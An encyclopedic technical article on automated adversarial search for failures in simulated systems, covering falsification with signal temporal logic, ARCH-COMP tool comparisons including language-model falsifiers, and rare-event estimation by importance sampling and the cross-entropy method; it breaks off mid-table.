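# Automated adversarial search for worst-case scenarios in interacting systems

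## The parts of a failure search

Automated adversarial search is a family of methods for finding the conditions under which a simulated system fails. A program picks the conditions, runs the simulation, measures how close the run came to failure and uses the result to pick the next conditions. Engineers apply such methods to driving software and aircraft collision avoidance, and related methods search for the worst outages in power grids and the worst shocks to banks and markets. Since 2025 researchers have also applied these methods to AI agents that trade, negotiate and work together. The search is called adversarial because the program steers towards failure, as an opponent would, whether or not the system has any real opponents.

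Failure searches in different fields share the same structure, though the vocabulary differs. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) describes this structure for machines that combine software with physical components, such as robots, cars and aircraft. The description also applies to grids, banks and groups of agents, but it fits less well, mostly where the system contains agents that adapt.

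### The five parts

Suppose a self-driving car approaches a crossing at 40 km/h while a pedestrian stands at the kerb. The system under test is the driving program, which receives sensor readings and returns commands to steer, brake or accelerate. A simulator moves the car and the pedestrian forward in small time steps and computes the sensor readings at each step. The search can vary the disturbances, which here are the pedestrian's change of pace at each step and the error in the car's measurement of the pedestrian's position. Engineers set limits on both, perhaps 3 metres per second for the pedestrian and 1 metre for the error. They also define failure, for example as "the moving car touches the pedestrian". The last part is a search rule, which picks the next scenario to run.

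In the survey's notation, x is the whole sequence of disturbances in a run, and f is the simulator with the driving program inside it. A run produces a history of states, s = f(x), and fails if s breaks the requirement ψ. There are too many possible sequences for any computer to try them all. Ten seconds at ten steps a second makes 100 steps, and if the pedestrian can only slow down, keep pace or speed up at each one, there are 3^100 sequences, or about 5 × 10^47.

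Failure is often hard to define. If the requirement forbids any contact at all, a pedestrian who runs into the side of a stationary car counts as a failure, and the search will return such cases. Engineers often write requirements in temporal logic, a formal language that attaches times and thresholds to measured quantities. In one of the survey's examples, two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. A computer can use such a statement to calculate a robustness score, the margin by which a run meets the requirement. This score can guide the search, which a plain pass or fail cannot do. A single recorded run can refute a requirement that forbids a bad event, such as "the car never hits the pedestrian". A requirement that demands a good event, such as "the car eventually gets past the crossing", needs a deadline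 before a finite run can refute it, since a car that has waited an hour might still move.

Search rules range from drawing scenarios at random to quite elaborate methods. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the yearly ARCH-COMP contest among failure-finding tools. One new entrant trains a reinforcement-learning agent to choose the inputs. Another, GLLMPro, sends a language model the requirement and the scores of earlier tests and asks it for new inputs to try.

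Most of these tools are black-box, meaning they use only the inputs and outputs of a simulation. A white-box method analyzes the design itself, such as the equations of a controller or the weights of a neural network, and can sometimes prove that no allowed disturbance causes a failure. The proof has to cover every possible execution, so white-box methods scale poorly to large systems. Corso and colleagues note that engineers can formally verify properties of small neural networks from their weights, but that networks with millions of parameters are generally too large. Black-box search can't provide such a proof, but it can handle larger systems, and it lets a company submit a product for testing without revealing how it works. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* describes a test that found failures in an aircraft collision avoidance system, even though the searchers could not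 see the simulator's state and could influence events only through the seed of its random number generator.

### Failures with no broken part

A component failure occurs when one part stops working as designed, such as when a brake line leaks or a camera goes dark and the car hits a pedestrian. In an interaction failure, every part works as designed, but their combined behavior violates the requirement.

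*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes step by step the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after a maintenance stop and warming it with ethylbenzene, which unexpectedly reacted with the catalyst pellets and produced gas. Meanwhile, the liquid in a separation vessel rose above its maximum level, so an automatic protection system closed the line to the flare, which liquid must not enter. Closing the line also trapped the gas. Pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor blew up. The safety equipment had worked as designed until the vessels burst.

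The crossing is a smaller example. Suppose the driving program slows for anyone near the kerb and speeds up again once the person stands still, while the pedestrian stops for an approaching car and sets off once it slows. Both rules are sensible, but with the wrong timing, the car speeds up because the pedestrian has stopped, just as the pedestrian sets off because the car has slowed. A tester who examined only the car or only the pedestrian would find nothing to correct. A requirement about collisions concerns both together, so Corso and colleagues conclude that the test has to run the combined system.

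The Moerdijk explosion also shows that a search can only find new combinations of what the simulator's builders put in. Designers and operators believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed, and nobody had repeated the tests. A simulator built on that belief would have left out the reaction, so no search over valves, flows and temperatures would have produced this explosion.

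### Disturbances with and without aims

Stanford AI Lab lists sensor noise, weather and the behaviour of other agents together as disturbances. In a simulation, each is a sequence of numbers that the search can set, but they differ in how they respond to the system.

Engineers can estimate the frequency of fog, sensor noise and burst tyres from records, and rewriting the driving program does not change it. But people with aims of their own choose their actions in response to what the system does. Examples are a pedestrian who has learned that self-driving cars always yield, a driver who wants to cut in, a trader who profits from a bank's forced sales, and an attacker who writes messages to an AI agent. After engineers repair one weakness, the attacker moves on to another.

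The survey's formal set-up fixes the system and its environment and varies only the disturbances, each with a likelihood p(x) taken from data or expert judgement. This suits disturbances such as fog much better than it suits traders, whose choices may change as soon as the system does. STPA, the hazard-analysis method Leveson presents, instead does not distinguish between intentional and unintentional causes. Analysts list every scenario that leads to a loss so that designers can remove it. That seems right where designers can remove the scenario. Where they can only make it rarer, they need to know how often it will occur, and then it matters a good deal whether somebody stands to gain from it.

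### Three tasks

Corso and colleagues separate three tasks that a casual reader might take for one.

The first is falsification, which means finding any x for which f(x) breaks ψ. It produces a concrete failing run that engineers can replay and debug, and it doesn't require likelihoods. But the run may be very unlikely. For example, a collision in which the pedestrian reverses direction four times in two seconds proves that the program has a defect, but doesn't show whether a real car would ever encounter it.

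Most-likely failure analysis also considers likelihood, looking for the x with the largest p(x) among all those for which f(x) violates ψ. This helps an engineer who has time to repair only one thing, and it filters out some freak scenarios, although p(x) alone can't settle whether a scenario could occur in the world. The result depends on the likelihood model. If the engineers underestimate how often pedestrians start running, the search may rank the wrong failure first.

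The third task estimates the probability of failure, which the survey writes as an average over the likelihood model:

P_fail = E[1{f(x) ∉ ψ}]

The term in braces equals 1 for a run that breaks the requirement and 0 for one that meets it. Regulators and insurers need the failure rate because, for many systems, no design avoids every failure, so they have to decide whether the rate is low enough.

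The probability of the most likely failure does not determine the failure rate. Suppose the most likely collision at the crossing has a probability of one in ten million. If no other sequence of disturbances leads to a collision, the failure rate is also one in ten million. If 10,000 other sequences do, each about as likely, the rate is about one in a thousand, even though the most likely failure is the same. An engineer also cannot learn the cause of failures from the failure rate alone. Simulations run to estimate the rate usually produce some failing runs, which help, but the most likely failure may not be among them.

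### Why random testing is not enough

The obvious method is to draw scenarios at random from the likelihood model, run them and count the collisions. This is sound in principle but far too slow when failures are rare.

Let p be the true chance of failure in one run. The chance that n independent runs all pass is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, the largest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record. The Canadian statistician Hanley proposed this as the "rule of three" in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a paper addressed to surgeons, recommends it as a guard against calling an operation safe because nothing has gone wrong yet. For 3 million clean runs, the rule gives a rate of about one in a million. A car that hit the pedestrian at that rate would still pass all 3 million runs about 5% of the time, so the tester can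 say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is lower. If a fleet made ten million such crossings a day, the record would be compatible with up to ten collisions daily.

Even this modest statement takes a lot of computing time to support. At ten seconds a run, 3 million runs take a single computer 347 days. Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025) point out in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* that some industrial models need hours for one simulation. At an hour each, the same test would take 342 years of computing. If the driving program changes, the runs must be repeated, because the old ones are evidence about the old version. The number of runs needed also depends on the formula. Corso and colleagues give a general-purpose bound, Hoeffding's inequality, under which the same 3 million clean runs establish only that the failure rate is below about one in 1,300. Establishing a rate below one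 in a million with this bound would take about 1.8 trillion runs.

Guided search can be far better than random search at finding a failure. One requirement in the 2025 contest, for a simulated automatic transmission, is that the speed must stay below 120 for the first 20 seconds, whatever the driver does with the throttle and brake. When every tool had to use the same fixed input format, random search made ten attempts of up to 1,500 runs each and never broke the requirement. By the rule of three, 15,000 runs without a failure mean that a randomly drawn input probably has less than a one in 5,000 chance of causing one. FReaK, a tool that builds a simplified model of the system from a few runs and uses it to choose the next, broke the requirement in all ten attempts, after four or five runs on average.

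Guided search does not always have this advantage. Two other guided tools, ARIsTEO and ATheNA, also found nothing on that requirement. On a neighbouring one, a limit on engine speed, random search needed 19 runs on average and beat three of the guided tools, because failures there are common and guidance helps little. For the third task, the survey describes importance sampling, which samples failures more often than they would naturally occur and then corrects for the oversampling.

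### When the search finds nothing

If a guided search runs the crossing 3 million times and finds no collision, that is weaker evidence of safety than 3 million random runs without a collision, even though the guided search tried harder to find one. The rule of three requires independent runs drawn from the likelihood model, and a guided search chooses each run based on earlier ones. It may have used all its runs on variations of one near miss while a collision lay elsewhere. Without some further guarantee, the empty result proves nothing about the system's safety. In *Part-X*, Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021) call the lack of such guarantees a major limitation that keeps falsification out of certification procedures.

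A white-box proof can show that no failure exists, but only for systems small enough to allow it. A weaker substitute is to measure how thoroughly the tests cover the space of disturbances, for example by the radius of the largest ball in that space that contains no tested scenario. A small radius means that no large region went untested, though a failure can still lie in a small untested region.

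Pedrielli and colleagues' method, Part-X, aims to provide a statistical guarantee. It divides the space of scenarios into regions and fits each with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the robustness score between tested points and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It splits and resamples the regions it cannot yet classify as safe or failing, then reports bounds on the share of the space that fails. This share equals the probability of failure only if all scenarios are equally likely, but the bounds are still useful to an engineer whose search has found no failures.

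It is less clear how far to trust Part-X's bounds. Another requirement in the 2025 contest is that, in a line of five simulated cars, the gap between the last two must keep returning to at least 8 units and stay there for five seconds. Part-X found no violation in ten attempts and reported, with 95% confidence, an upper bound of zero on the failing share. Using the same input format, FReaK found violations in all ten attempts, after about 1,350 runs on average. Khandait and colleagues report both results but decline to analyse the bounds in depth. Most likely, the failing region is very small, and the Gaussian processes predicted safe scores throughout because they had no data from inside it.

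## Falsification: scoring each run and choosing the next

Falsification tools differ mostly in how they use the robustness scores of past runs to choose the next one, but many of them can fail when the score is badly behaved.

### From a requirement to a number

Falsification tools commonly use a temporal logic called signal temporal logic (STL). Its simplest statement compares a quantity with a threshold, for example "speed is at most 120". The words "not", "and" and "or" combine such statements, and "always" and "eventually" apply them to a window of time. The score of a statement follows from the scores of its parts:

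| Statement | Score |
|---|---|
| speed is at most 120 at time t | 120 − speed(t) |
| not φ | the score of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two scores |
| φ or ψ | the larger of the two scores |
| always φ, from time a to time b | the minimum of φ's score over the window |
| eventually φ, from time a to time b | the maximum of φ's score over the window |

An "always" requirement takes the lowest score over time because one bad moment violates it, and an "eventually" requirement takes the highest because one good moment satisfies it. A run that scores below zero is a counterexample.

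The rules also cover nested statements. One requirement for the ARCH-COMP contest's line of five cars is that, at every moment of the first 70 seconds, the gap between the last two must reach at least 15 at some point in the next 30 seconds. The score is

min over t in [0, 70] of ( max over t′ in [t, t + 30] of ( gap(t′) − 15 ) )

If the gap never exceeds 14 between seconds 40 and 70, the inner maximum at t = 40 is at most −1, and the run fails.

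*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) works through a simpler case, the contest's speed limit of 120 for the automatic transmission during the first 20 seconds. The score is 120 minus the highest speed in that window. The throttle ranges from 0 to 100 and the brake from 0 to 325. A pedal can move in infinitely many ways, so the search sets only 7 throttle positions and 3 brake positions, evenly spaced over a 50-second run, and joins each pedal's positions with a smooth curve. Those ten numbers define a scenario.

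With full throttle at the first three points, none afterwards and no braking, the speed within the window peaks at 119.6, for a score of about +0.4. The car passes 120 shortly after the window ends, which doesn't count. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2 at second 20, for a score of about −0.2, which is a counterexample. A stationary car would also pass, but with a score of 120, so the run that scored +0.4 is the better one to adjust.

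The search can set a car's pedals directly, because they can take any position at any time, but it can't set a self-driving car's camera images this way, because they depend on where the car has driven. In *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024) therefore let the search vary the car's surroundings, and the simulator computes what the sensors pick up.

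### Simple search rules and where they get stuck

Simulated annealing makes a small random change to the current input and runs the system on the new input. If the score falls, it keeps the change. If the score rises by Δ, it keeps the change with probability exp(−Δ/T), where the "temperature" T shrinks as the search goes on. A change that raises the score by 1 point is kept 61% of the time at T = 2, and less than 1% of the time at T = 0.2. Early in the search, this lets it escape a local minimum, an input that scores lower than its neighbours but isn't the lowest overall.

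Evolutionary search keeps a population of inputs. It drops those with high scores and makes new ones by mixing the numbers in the remaining inputs and changing a few at random. CMA-ES, a variant common in falsification tools, samples each generation from a normal distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the inputs with the lowest scores.

These methods struggle because every minimum or maximum in the formula discards all values but one. In the transmission example, only the peak speed counts. The last two throttle points, at about 42 and 50 seconds, can't affect the score, and a numerical search has to discover this by trial. When a small change in input moves the worst moment to a different time, the slope of the score can also change abruptly, which misleads methods that extrapolate from it.

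The problem is worse when a requirement mixes units. Another transmission requirement is that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute (rpm) for 30 seconds, the car's speed must stay below 35 for the first 4 seconds. "If φ then ψ" means "not φ, or ψ", so the score is the larger of the two parts' scores. Suppose the engine peaks at 3,400 rpm and the car reaches 50 in the first 4 seconds. The engine part scores +400 and the speed part −15, so the run scores 400. It would also score 400 if the car had reached only 20. The speed doesn't affect the score until the engine part has fallen almost to zero.

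*Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals* (Ernst and Fejlek, 2024) reports 50 CMA-ES searches, each started from a random input, on a transmission requirement about engine speed alone. Of these, 12 found a counterexample within 2,500 runs. When a clause about car speed was added with "and", any input that broke the original requirement still broke the combined one, but none of the 50 searches found such an input. This is probably because "and" takes the smaller of the two clauses' scores, and margins in car speed are usually far smaller than margins in rpm, so the score mostly reflected car speed. For requirements about the gear, which takes only the values 1 to 4, the score stays constant over large regions, and CMA-ES usually stopped almost at once because no neighbouring input scored better.

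ForeSee, one of the contest tools, handles mixed units by scoring only some parts of the formula and treating the rest as true or false. It uses a tree search to decide which parts to score. Ernst and Fejlek's algorithm works without the score. It picks a random target for the system's output, finds the earlier run that came closest to it, and makes a random change to that run's input. It picks runs with unusual outputs more often, so the search spreads into behaviour it hasn't yet produced, even where the score is flat.

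### Surrogates and Bayesian optimisation

Annealing and evolution make little use of old runs, which is wasteful when each run takes an hour. A search can instead fit a surrogate model, a fast statistical approximation of the simulator, to all the runs so far. It uses the surrogate to pick a promising input, runs that input on the real simulator, and refits the surrogate with the result.

In Bayesian optimisation the surrogate is usually a Gaussian process, which rests on the assumption that similar inputs have similar scores. A function called the kernel states how similar. A common choice is

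k(u, v) = s² exp(−(u − v)² / 2ℓ²)

where s is the typical size of the variation in scores and ℓ is the distance over which inputs stay related. After n noise-free runs with scores y, the predicted score at a new input u and its variance are

m(u) = μ + k(u)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − μ)

σ²(u) = s² − k(u)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(u)

Here μ is the score expected before any data, k(u) lists the kernel values between u and the earlier inputs, and K holds the kernel values among the earlier inputs. The prediction is a weighted combination of past scores, and the uncertainty grows with distance from past runs.

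An acquisition rule then picks the next input. A simple one is the lower confidence bound,

a(u) = m(u) − 2σ(u)

and the search runs whichever input has the smallest a(u). An input can win because its predicted score is low or because the prediction is very uncertain.

One step is short enough to do by hand. Reduce the transmission problem to a single number, a throttle position held for the whole run with the brake off. Suppose that throttle 40 gave a top speed of 80 (score 40) and throttle 80 gave 110 (score 10). Take μ = 25, s = 20 and ℓ = 40. Dividing the kernel by s² gives a correlation r, and the two past runs have a correlation of exp(−40²/3,200) = 0.607. With only two runs, the matrix formula for the prediction reduces to

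m(u) = 25 + 38.1 × (r₄₀ − r₈₀)

where r₄₀ and r₈₀ are the correlations of u with the two runs, and 38.1 is 15 / (1 − 0.607). For full throttle, r₄₀ = 0.325 and r₈₀ = 0.882, so the predicted score is 25 − 21.3 = 3.7. The variance formula gives

σ² = 400 × [1 − (0.325² + 0.882² − 2 × 0.607 × 0.325 × 0.882) / (1 − 0.607²)] ≈ 60

so σ is about 7.8. The same arithmetic for two other positions gives:

| Throttle | Predicted score m | Uncertainty σ | m − 2σ |
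|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.0 | 14.8 | 13.4 |
| 60 | 25.0 | 3.5 | 18.0 |
| 100 | 3.7 | 7.8 | −11.8 |

Full throttle has the lowest bound, so the search runs it, and the simulator returns a speed of 120.2 and a score of −0.2. The surrogate had predicted a narrow pass, but the bound allowed for a failure. The rule also ranks throttle 0 ahead of throttle 60, although its predicted score is much higher, because the surrogate has little information there.

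### Surrogate failures that vanish

A surrogate can also predict failures that the real system doesn't have, so every tool has to confirm them on the original simulator. ARIsTEO, another contest tool, fits a linear formula that predicts the next output from a few recent inputs and outputs, and searches that formula for failures. When a predicted failure turns out to be false, ARIsTEO adds the run to its data and refits. FReaK also fits a linear model, but it transforms the quantities first so that the model can capture some nonlinear behaviour. It then computes all the linear model's possible behaviours and solves exactly for the lowest-scoring run, instead of sampling as other tools do.

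In *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025) train a neural network to imitate the system. They can then use the many existing attacks on neural networks, which look for small input changes that alter a network's output. If an attack succeeds on the network but not on the system, their tool adds a constraint that rules out the false counterexample and attacks again. Training the network takes a lot of computing, so they also offer a decision tree as a surrogate that needs less. The tree splits the inputs into boxes, each with a predicted score, and the path to a failing box shows which inputs matter.

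A false alarm from the surrogate wastes one real run. Missing a real failure is worse, because the search may never test near it and the results will not show the omission. Part-X's mistaken upper bound of zero probably came from such a miss.

### Simulators of differing fidelity

Many systems already have a cheap approximation in the form of a cruder simulator. Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2024), in *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems*, combine several simulators in one Gaussian process. They model the score on a better simulator as a multiple of the score on the cruder one plus a correction,

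ρ_high(e) = η ρ_low(e) + gap(e)

where e is the scenario and the gap is a Gaussian process of its own. Cheap runs show the general shape of the score, and a few expensive ones show where the cheap simulator misleads.

The acquisition rule now has to choose a simulator as well as a scenario. Shahrooei and colleagues use entropy search, which measures how much a run would reduce uncertainty about where the worst scenario e* lies:

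α(e) = H(P(e*)) − E[H(P(e* | result at e))]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and E is the average over the run's possible results. The search then picks the scenario and simulator with the largest α/λ, where λ is the computation a run on that simulator takes. In their pole-balancing task, a run on the best simulator takes 20.8 times as much computation as a run on the crudest. If a run on the best one would remove 0.6 units of uncertainty and a run on the crudest 0.1, the search picks the crudest, which removes 0.1 per unit of computation against 0.03. Each additional crude run removes less uncertainty, so eventually the search picks the best simulator.

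On five tasks (pole balancing, a lunar landing and three kinds of driving), this reduced the cost per confirmed failure by 3% to 70% compared with Bayesian optimisation on the best simulator alone. The savings aren't purely in computing time, because the cost ratio also includes a term for how similar the simulators' outputs are. For the same number of steps, the search on the best simulator alone found more real failures in four of the five tasks. The method suits a tester who is short of computing time, and it needs a crude simulator that resembles the best one.

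### Too many dimensions

The main weakness of Gaussian processes appears when there are many inputs, so the one-knob example doesn't show it. With ℓ = 40, two throttle positions at a typical random distance have a correlation of about 0.59, so the score at one helps considerably in predicting the score at the other. With ten such knobs, the typical correlation between two random inputs is 0.59 to the tenth power, or about 0.005, and each run is almost no help in predicting scores in the rest of the space. A longer ℓ restores the correlation, but only by assuming that the score changes slowly, and nested minima and maxima often break that assumption. Elimelech and colleagues note that Bayesian optimisation can lose much of its performance on complex requirements for this reason.

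One remedy is to model only a small region. TuRBO keeps a box around the best input so far, doubling its sides after a series of improvements and halving them after a series of failures to improve. In Shahrooei and colleagues' highway task, which has nine variables, TuRBO on the best simulator alone found system failures with less computation than their three-simulator method. Engineers can also reduce the number of control points, but the search will then miss any failure that needs faster pedal movements than the remaining points allow.

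### How the tools compare

ARCH-COMP is the main public comparison of these tools. Under the 2025 rules, each tool makes ten attempts at each requirement, with at most 1,500 runs per attempt. Teams use their own computers and submit the inputs they found, which the organisers rerun where they can. The contest reports how many attempts succeeded and the average number of runs in the successful ones. This average excludes failed attempts, so a tool that succeeds only when it happens to find a failing input early can look fast.

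Teams may choose their own input format or use a fixed one. With a free choice of format, Khandait and colleagues report these results, as successful attempts out of ten with the average number of runs in brackets:

| Tool and method | Speed at most 120 | Engine-and-speed rule | All gaps in the five-car line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0 | 10 (251) | 7 (338) |
| ATheNA, simulated annealing | 0 | 9 (192) | 10 (146) |
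| ForeSee, tree search with CMA-ES | 5 (406) | 10 (172) | 10 (158) |
| ConBO-LS, Bayesian optimisation | 0 | 9 (545) | 10 (232) |
| ARIsTEO, linear surrogate | 0 | 5 (397) | 7 (320) |
| FReaK, transformed linear surrogate | 10 (4.8) | 10 (6.2) | 10 (111) |

The engine-and-speed rule is a variant of the one above, with a limit of 50 for the first 8 seconds. The rule in the last column requires every gap between neighbouring cars to stay above 7.5 for 50 seconds.

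FReaK was the best contest tool on nearly every requirement in this format, so a surrogate can save many runs. But ARIsTEO also uses a surrogate and did worse than random sampling on the engine-and-speed rule. The kind of surrogate seems to matter more than whether a tool has one. FReaK's lead also depends on the format. With the fixed format, FReaK took 103 runs on average to break a requirement about fourth gear, while random sampling took 48.

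Khandait and colleagues declined to name a winner, and the conditions were uneven. ConBO-LS had to split its 1,500 runs among all the requirements for a model, ten of them for the transmission, so the table probably understates its performance. Part-X, which also uses Gaussian processes but took one requirement at a time, found a violation of the speed limit in all ten attempts, after 35 runs on average. ATheNA had an advantage because its team studied each model and added a hand-written term to the score. For the speed limit, that term rewarded high throttle and low braking, but ATheNA still never found a violation.

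### A language model as the search rule

In September 2026, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues presented LLM-Falsifier, which replaces the acquisition rule with a language model. The prompt contains the STL formula, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the ten most recent runs. Each run is listed with its score, its output at several times, and the critical time, which is the moment that determined the score. For the near miss on the transmission, the critical time is second 20, when the speed is 119.6. The model outputs ten numbers, the simulator runs them, and the result goes into the next prompt. The model also generates the first input, since the search doesn't start with random runs.

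With OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, this method ranked first on 14 of 21 requirements in the free format, including two ties, by success rate and then by average number of runs. It broke all 14 in every attempt, although the researchers capped each attempt at 100 runs to save money. On six of them, including the speed limit, the first run was always a counterexample. Some of the other wins are too small to mean much with ten attempts, such as 4.7 runs against FReaK's 6.2 on the engine-and-speed rule. The difference was larger on the gaps in the five-car line, where it needed 9 runs and FReaK needed 111.

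LLM-Falsifier never found a violation of the requirements about first and fourth gear, where the score is flat. On a controller for a levitating magnet, it found a violation in one attempt out of ten, while random sampling found one in all ten, after 39 runs on average.

To find out which parts of the prompt matter, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues removed them and tested a smaller model, gpt-5-nano. The table shows successful attempts out of ten, with average runs in brackets:

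| Prompt | Speed at most 120 | Engine-and-speed rule | A five-car rule (CC5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers and scores only | 9 (25.2) | 5 (60.2) | 10 (12.0) |
| Plus formula and signal names | 10 (1.4) | 9 (50.7) | 5 (59.0) |
| Plus outputs over time | 10 (1.4) | 10 (14.2) | 4 (49.5) |
| Plus critical time | 10 (1.2) | 10 (9.3) | 7 (29.0) |

For the speed limit, the names are nearly enough, since anyone who knows what a throttle does would press it. The reasoning of the open model gpt-oss-20b, which the researchers could read, contained almost the same explanation. The engine-and-speed rule requires a compromise between two quantities, and the outputs over time helped most there. On the five-car rule, the extra information made the search worse. Larger models generally did better, so newer ones may well improve on these results.

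LLM-Falsifier saves simulator runs, but not always time. On the transmission, each step with gpt-5-mini took about 82 seconds. If a simulation took one second, random sampling would find a violation of the engine-and-speed rule in about four minutes on average, while LLM-Falsifier would take over six. For an industrial model that needs an hour per run, the extra 82 seconds hardly matter.

Familiarity with the benchmarks could explain part of the result. Reports on the contest have been online since 2017, and the 2025 edition includes ATheNA's hints on how to break each requirement. Khandait and colleagues published that edition in December 2025, after the release of the GPT-5 models, but earlier editions or related papers may have been in the models' training data. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues did not test for this. Their prompt experiment can't show whether familiarity mattered, because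 adding the names "throttle", "brake" and "speed" lets a model both reason about a car and recognise a well-known benchmark.

Recall seems unlikely to explain the result on the speed limit, because common sense is enough to break that requirement. It also can't explain the result on one requirement for the magnet controller, which gpt-5-nano broke on the first run every time, even with the names and the formula removed. Perhaps the model proposed round or extreme values, which random sampling rarely hits. The model's large advantage on the gaps in the five-car line is harder to judge.

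GLLMPro, the language-model tool in the 2026 contest, used GPT-5 and the fixed format. In Khandait and colleagues' results, it also broke the speed limit on its first run in every attempt, but it was slower than random sampling on the requirements about first and fourth gear. The contest has five newer synthetic models, but the report lists no GLLMPro results for them. Their signals have names like "b1", so a poor result could come from either the unfamiliar models or the lack of meaningful names. A fairer test would use an unpublished model of a real machine with meaningful signal names.

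## Estimating the probability of rare failures

Falsification can stop at the first counterexample, but estimating the failure rate requires many failing runs, sampled in known proportions. When failures are rare, most of the computing time goes into producing these runs.

### The error of plain sampling

Random testing with the likelihood model p(x) also goes by the name of plain Monte Carlo sampling, and its estimate is the share of runs that fail. Let P be the true probability of failure. Each run counts as 1 with probability P and as 0 otherwise, which gives it a variance of P(1 − P). The average of n independent runs has a variance of P(1 − P)/n, so its typical error, as a fraction of P, is

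relative error = √(P(1 − P)/n) / P ≈ 1/√(nP)

The product nP is the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10% therefore takes about 100 failures, or 100/P runs.

The methods are easy to compare on a toy problem with a known answer. The scenario is a single number x drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and the system fails when x exceeds 5. The robustness score is 5 − x, and the failure probability P is about 2.9 in 10 million. Estimating P by plain random sampling with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 350 million runs, or 110 years on one computer at ten seconds a run.

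### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws the scenarios from another distribution q(x), called the proposal, under which failures are common. It then multiplies each failure by a weight, w(x) = p(x)/q(x), which is small if the proposal produces that scenario more often than the likelihood model would. The correction is exact because q cancels:

P = ∫ 1{x fails} p(x) dx = ∫ 1{x fails} w(x) q(x) dx

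The estimate is the average over n draws from q:

P̂ = (1/n) Σ 1{xᵢ fails} w(xᵢ)

In the toy problem, a natural proposal is the same bell curve centered at 5. Its weight is w(x) = exp(12.5 − 5x), and about half the draws fail. A draw at 5.5 counts as 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ of a failure, and a draw at 6 as 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. Averaging the weights of the failing draws with zeros for the passing draws gives a failure probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷.

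The relative error is now √((M/P² − 1)/n), where M is the average of 1{x fails} w(x)² under the proposal. Here M/P² is about 6.7, so a 10% relative error requires about 5.7/0.01 = 570 runs instead of 350 million.

An ideal proposal would draw only failures, in their natural proportions. Every weight would then equal P, so a single run would give P exactly. Building this proposal requires already knowing P, so the methods below approximate it.

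### Uneven weights in many dimensions

A driving scenario has hundreds of parameters, and small shifts in each can together make the importance weights very uneven. Suppose a scenario has 100 independent standard normal parameters and the proposal shifts each one's mean by 0.3. The weights average 1, but their mean square is exp(100 × 0.3²) = e⁹, or about 8,100. A typical draw has a weight of about 0.01, and about one draw in 740 accounts for half of the total weight. In a batch of 1,000 draws, one or two can largely determine the estimate.

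Uneven weights do no harm if the large ones fall on passing runs, which count as zero. This is why the toy problem worked even though its weights have a mean square of e²⁵. The shift helped by pointing directly toward the failures. If failure depends on only one of the 100 numbers, the other 99 shifts add only noise and multiply the mean squared weight by about 7,400.

According to Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, this growth in variance is why most driving tests based on importance sampling handle only short scenes with few moving objects. The gains on realistic systems have also been smaller than in the toy problem, where the saving was a factor of about 600,000. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, tested an entire driving system, including its learned perception, on a simulated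 highway. Their adaptive importance sampling was 2 to 20 times faster than plain sampling.

### A confident underestimate

Uneven weights tend to cause a large scatter in the results, but a proposal distribution that misses a whole group of failures can go undetected.

If the system in the toy problem also fails when x is below −4, the true probability of failure rises to about 3.2 in 100,000, almost all of it from the new region. With the proposal still centred on 5, a draw below −4 has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁹. A tester who makes 570 draws will see none and will report 2.9 in 10 million with an error of about 10%, which is too low by a factor of about 110. The estimator is still mathematically unbiased, because about one draw in 10¹⁹ would fall below −4 and have a weight above 10¹⁴, which corrects the average.

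*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this result. The theorem shows that the estimate settles on the probability of the region the tester knows about, and that the measured error is also small, so the usual diagnostic doesn't reveal the problem. The solution is a mixture of proposal distributions, with one centred on the most likely point of each failure region, but a tester of a black-box system doesn't know where those regions are.

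Arief and colleagues compute an upper bound on the probability of failure instead of estimating it directly. They train a neural network to classify scenarios as safe or failing, and set its threshold so that it never classifies a failing scenario as safe. They then find the most likely points in the region classified as failing, one at a time, and sample around all of them. If the network is inaccurate, the bound is too high, but it does not underestimate the probability. This guarantee holds only if any scenario more extreme than a failing one also fails. That is plausible for the size of a sensor error, but less so for the time at which a pedestrian starts to cross, because a collision may happen only if the pedestrian sets off at a particular moment, not earlier or later.

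### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method finds a proposal by trial. The tester chooses a family of distributions, such as bell curves with an adjustable mean, and the program repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of scenarios from the current proposal, which at first is the likelihood model itself, and run them.
2. Set a threshold at the score that separates the lowest-scoring 10% from the rest, or at zero if that score is already negative.
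3. Refit the proposal to the runs below the threshold, giving each the weight p(x)/q(x).
4. Once the threshold is zero, draw a final batch from the refitted proposal and compute the weighted estimate.

The name comes from the quantity that the refit minimises, a measure of the mismatch between the proposal and the ideal one. For a bell curve of fixed width, the new mean is simply the weighted average of the selected runs. In the original toy problem, with batches large enough to ignore chance, the proposal reaches the failures in four rounds:

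| Round | Mean of the proposal | The selected runs exceed | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
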